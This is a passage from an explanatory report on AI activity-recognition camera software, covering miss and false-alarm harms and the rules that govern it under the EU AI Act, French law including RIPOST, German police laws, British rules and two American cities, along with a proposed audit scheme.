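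Misses are probably concentrated at night, when the French software was weakest and most track intrusions happen. Most of the people it misses would have gone unnoticed without the software too, so a miss leaves them no worse off. But if the railway cuts its night patrols because it has the software, a trespasser whom a patrol would have found goes without help, and the buyer should count that miss as a harm the system has caused.

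## Checking what the law allows and which tests it requires

A system may be illegal even if its benefits outweigh these harms, and being legal does not mean it has passed an accuracy test. A buyer needs to check which events, if any, the law allows a system to label, and whether anyone must measure or publish its error rates before it goes into use. Legislators have mostly set detailed rules on permitted uses and left error rates to suppliers and operators.

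### How the EU's AI Act treats a label

The EU's 2024 AI Act has no category for activity recognition, so the rules that apply depend on what a label describes. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which can include data about how they move. Its introductory notes exclude software that detects obvious gestures or movements without using them to infer an emotion. Software that detects raised arms therefore falls outside the definition, but it would probably fall inside if it labelled the same person "angry" or "about to attack".

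The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Station cameras usually film staff as well as passengers, so a railway that used an "anger" label could breach the workplace ban.

Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. The Act bans systems that do this to deduce characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and classes systems that infer other protected characteristics as high-risk. Labels such as "fight" or "intrusion" describe what people are doing, so they would not normally count as biometric categorisation.

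Behaviour detection that infers neither emotions nor protected characteristics can still be high-risk if its use appears in the Act's Annex III. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this list covers law enforcement. The law enforcement entries concern uses such as lie detection, evidence assessment and the profiling of suspects, so it is debatable whether they include a police fight detector. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification. A buyer should ask for the supplier's own classification in writing.

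The EU postponed the high-risk rules in an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The dates that matter for cameras are now these:

- **2 February 2025:** the bans on certain uses of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation took effect.
- **2 August 2026:** operators of permitted systems of either kind had to start telling the people exposed to them, with an exception for lawful crime detection.
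- **2 December 2027:** the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III begin, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms.

More bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require anyone to state how accurate a behaviour detector is. From December 2027, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify a minimum or a metric, so a supplier might declare a ROC-AUC and leave the buyer to work out how many false alarms to expect.

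EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment before large-scale monitoring of public places, but the operator need not publish the assessment or include an error rate in it.

### Why a French town needs more than permission to film

The AI Act does not replace national law on what public authorities may do with their cameras. In the Conseil d'État case *Commune de Nice* (2026), the city wanted software to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours and alert the municipal police. CNIL, the data protection regulator, concluded in May 2025 that French law didn't permit this, and the city went to court.

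On 30 January 2026 the court rejected Nice's argument that the law letting it film the street also covered analysing the pictures. The argument has some appeal, since an officer could lawfully watch the same camera for the same cars. But the law lists the purposes for which towns may film without mentioning algorithms, and the judges refused to treat that omission as permission for systematic automated analysis. They added that the ruling would be the same even if the software were not high-risk under the AI Act, so a supplier's assurance that its product is "not high-risk" doesn't make it legal to use on a French street.

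### What the 2023 Olympics law required

Some transport operators and towns had already used such software when its legality was uncertain, according to *Rapport d'information*, the Sénat's review of the trial (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025). Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 gave them a legal basis until 31 March 2025 (Journal officiel, 2023). It left the list of events to a decree, so the government can change the list without another vote in Parliament. The decree named the eight events described earlier.

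The article required a validation report and a test under conditions similar to real use. An official body then had to certify that the software met the legal requirements and publish the certificate before anyone used the software. The training, validation and test data had to be relevant and representative. During use, the operator had to keep a register of what staff did about the alarms. The government also had to give Parliament a public evaluation at the end.

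The article sets no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate. It requires publication of the certificate but not of the validation report, so a town could know that a product had passed but not how many events it missed. Error counts became public only through the final evaluation, after the cameras had been in use for months.

The article also let the state select a sample of footage for training and keep it for up to twelve months, so the law alone does not explain the lack of retraining in the 2024 trial. Dumont and de La Gontrie report that the Interior Ministry decided against software that learns during use, which they say would have raised questions about data and civil liberties.

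### From the end of the trial to RIPOST

Parliament tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a transport security law. According to the Conseil d'État, the Constitutional Council struck the amendment down on 24 April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill. The ruling did not address the software's merits.

The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games. The bill, which Parliament adopted on 5 February 2026, reopened the trial until the end of 2027. The special legal basis for the software had by then lapsed for at least ten months, and the Nice ruling came during that time.

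RIPOST, a broad law on everyday security, followed within months. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August 2026 (RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026)). Its article 50, in the version that the Assemblée nationale adopted in July, extends the trial to 31 December 2030. The software may now also cover events other than sport, leisure and culture if large crowds or other circumstances particularly expose them to terrorism or serious violence. It may cover exposed buildings and public places too, once the interior minister has listed them. The length of each permit depends on the place:

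| Where the cameras film | How long one authorisation lasts |
|---|---|
| Exposed events, their surroundings and the public transport serving them | One month, renewable |
| Listed buildings and places under a permanent risk | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |
| Listed buildings and places under an exceptional risk | As long as the risk is expected to last, up to three months, renewable |
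| Drones | As long as the permit for the drone cameras |

The three-month limit that La Quadrature du Net mentions applies only to exceptional risks. At a permanently exposed site, the software can run for as long as the cameras are authorised, though the authority must suspend its permission if the conditions no longer hold.

RIPOST also removes the list of services that could receive the alarms, which included the police, the fire service and the security staff of SNCF and RATP. The new text refers only to the "competent" security services and leaves the choice to a decree.

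The Conseil d'État noted that people worship, protest or express opinions at some of the new places and events. It accepted the extension because the purpose was still narrow and the existing safeguards, including the ban on face recognition, still applied. It also repeated CNIL's request that the minister justify each building or place where the risk is not permanent. The list was still unpublished in early September, according to La Quadrature du Net.

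RIPOST keeps the test, the validation report and the certificate from 2023 but adds no accuracy requirement. Parliament still hasn't set a maximum error rate or required anyone to count misses.

This fits poorly with the Sénat's finding in February 2025 that the trial's results were inconclusive. Dumont and de La Gontrie proposed a longer trial in more places, which RIPOST provides. They also wanted better training for operators, better information for the public, and a stronger and clearer evaluation, but article 50 doesn't change the rules on any of these.

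The Conseil d'État expects the extra years to allow a better evaluation. They could, because permanent sites would give technicians time to calibrate the software and would show how it performs on ordinary days. But unless operators start counting the events the software misses, its miss rate will remain unknown, as it did in the first trial. The next evaluation is also due only in 2030, shortly before the trial ends, and it is unclear whether the old evaluation committee will return.

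Rather than wait, some senators filed a bill on 12 May 2026 to make the software generally available (Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026)). In their reasons, published by the Sénat, they argue that the trial revealed no abuses and that the software is objective. The trial can't establish that the software is objective without error rates for different groups of people.

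### Shops in France

RIPOST doesn't cover theft detection in shops. The Assemblée nationale adopted a separate bill for a trial in shops until the end of 2027. Software would flag predetermined events that might reveal a theft, and shops would have to inform customers beforehand. The bill has since stalled, according to La Quadrature du Net.

Police can run analysis software on stored footage during a criminal investigation, but this doesn't cover a shopkeeper who wants a live alarm. La Quadrature du Net says the Conseil d'État and CNIL have both found live shoplifting software illegal, and it urges customers to complain to shops that use it. A French shop would therefore take a legal risk with any such system, however accurate.

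### German police laws

In Germany, each state writes its own police law. Baden-Württemberg amended its Police Act in 2017 to let police analyse certain footage automatically, which made the Mannheim trial possible. The software may look only for patterns of behaviour that point to a criminal offence. That includes hitting and kicking, which the French decree leaves out. Crowding is not an offence, so the Act would not obviously allow an alarm for a crowded platform, which France permits.

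The provision sets no maximum for misses or false alarms. Hesse passed its own rules on AI video analysis in December 2024, and Berlin passed its own in December 2025, before its police switched on the software at Kottbusser Tor.

### Britain and two American cities

Britain has no law specifically on activity recognition. Operators must follow general data protection and equality law, which requires an impact assessment for large-scale monitoring of public places but doesn't require them to publish error rates. Police forces and councils in England and Wales must also have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, last revised in 2021. The code calls for regular audits and published reports, but not for counts of the events a system misses. In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies.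 It asked whether the framework should also cover software that draws inferences from people's bodies and movements.

American cities often regulate how officials obtain surveillance technology instead of listing permitted behaviours. New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology, and gives the public 45 days to comment. The policy must describe what the technology can do and whether it might affect protected groups differently. The act does not require the police to publish recall or precision figures.

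San Francisco's 2019 ordinance goes further by requiring city departments to get the elected supervisors' approval for their policies and to report on the technology every year. In March 2024, voters loosened this requirement for the police, who may now use a new technology for a year before submitting a policy. A police trial could therefore finish before the supervisors vote on it.

### Spot audits and who could carry them out

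CNIL inspected the French trial six times during the Olympics and three times afterwards. According to Dumont and de La Gontrie, it checked the public notices, the impact assessments, data security and whether the software complied with the law. Inspectors making such checks can find a system lawful without examining how often it is wrong.

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a tougher audit that Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed for cities that analyse street footage with AI. Before any output left the city's system, the operator would declare which cameras it came from, what period it covered and what it was for. An independent body called the Recorder would check the declaration against the legal rules and log its decision in a tamper-resistant record. The Recorder would not see the footage or the output, so an operator could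 claim to be looking for a missing child and do something else. Unannounced audits are meant to catch this by comparing the declaration with what the operator released.

Fujii wants the expected penalty for misuse to exceed the expected gain, but he does not specify how often audits should happen. If auditors examined 2% of releases and always recognised misuse, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the gain. An operator who bypassed the system would leave no record to audit, and the people the Recorder oversees could come to influence it. The scheme also would not correct an unfair rule, so a city with a discriminatory loitering rule could pass every audit.

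Fujii's audits would detect misuse of a system's output but not its errors, so a false alarm sent for a permitted purpose would pass. An auditor could also use surprise to test accuracy, by staging events on randomly chosen cameras without telling the operators. To check false alarms, the auditor would need the footage, which Fujii deliberately withholds from the Recorder, so a separate body would have to do this under its own privacy rules.

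The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Permitted uses | Required tests | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Depends on national law; bans on some emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Impact assessment now; declared accuracy for high-risk systems from December 2027 | None required |
| France, public places | Events set by decree, at exposed events and listed sites, until the end of 2030 | Realistic test, validation report and published certificate; no accuracy threshold | Evaluation of the 2024 trial, with false alarms but no systematic count of misses |
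| France, shops | No specific permission for live theft detection | None specific | None required |
| Baden-Württemberg | Behaviour that points to a criminal offence | Impact assessment; no accuracy threshold | Mannheim evaluation due in early 2027 |
| Berlin | Behaviour detection under the police law amended in December 2025 | Impact assessment | Continuous monitoring began only in October 2026 |
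| United Kingdom | No specific list; general data protection and equality law | Impact assessment; no accuracy threshold | TfL's review of Willesden Green, without miss rates |
| New York City | Police uses covered by a published policy | Draft policy 90 days before use; no accuracy threshold | Policies, with no duty to give error rates |
| San Francisco | Uses that the supervisors approve, with a year's grace for police | Policy and impact report | Annual reports, with no duty to give error rates |
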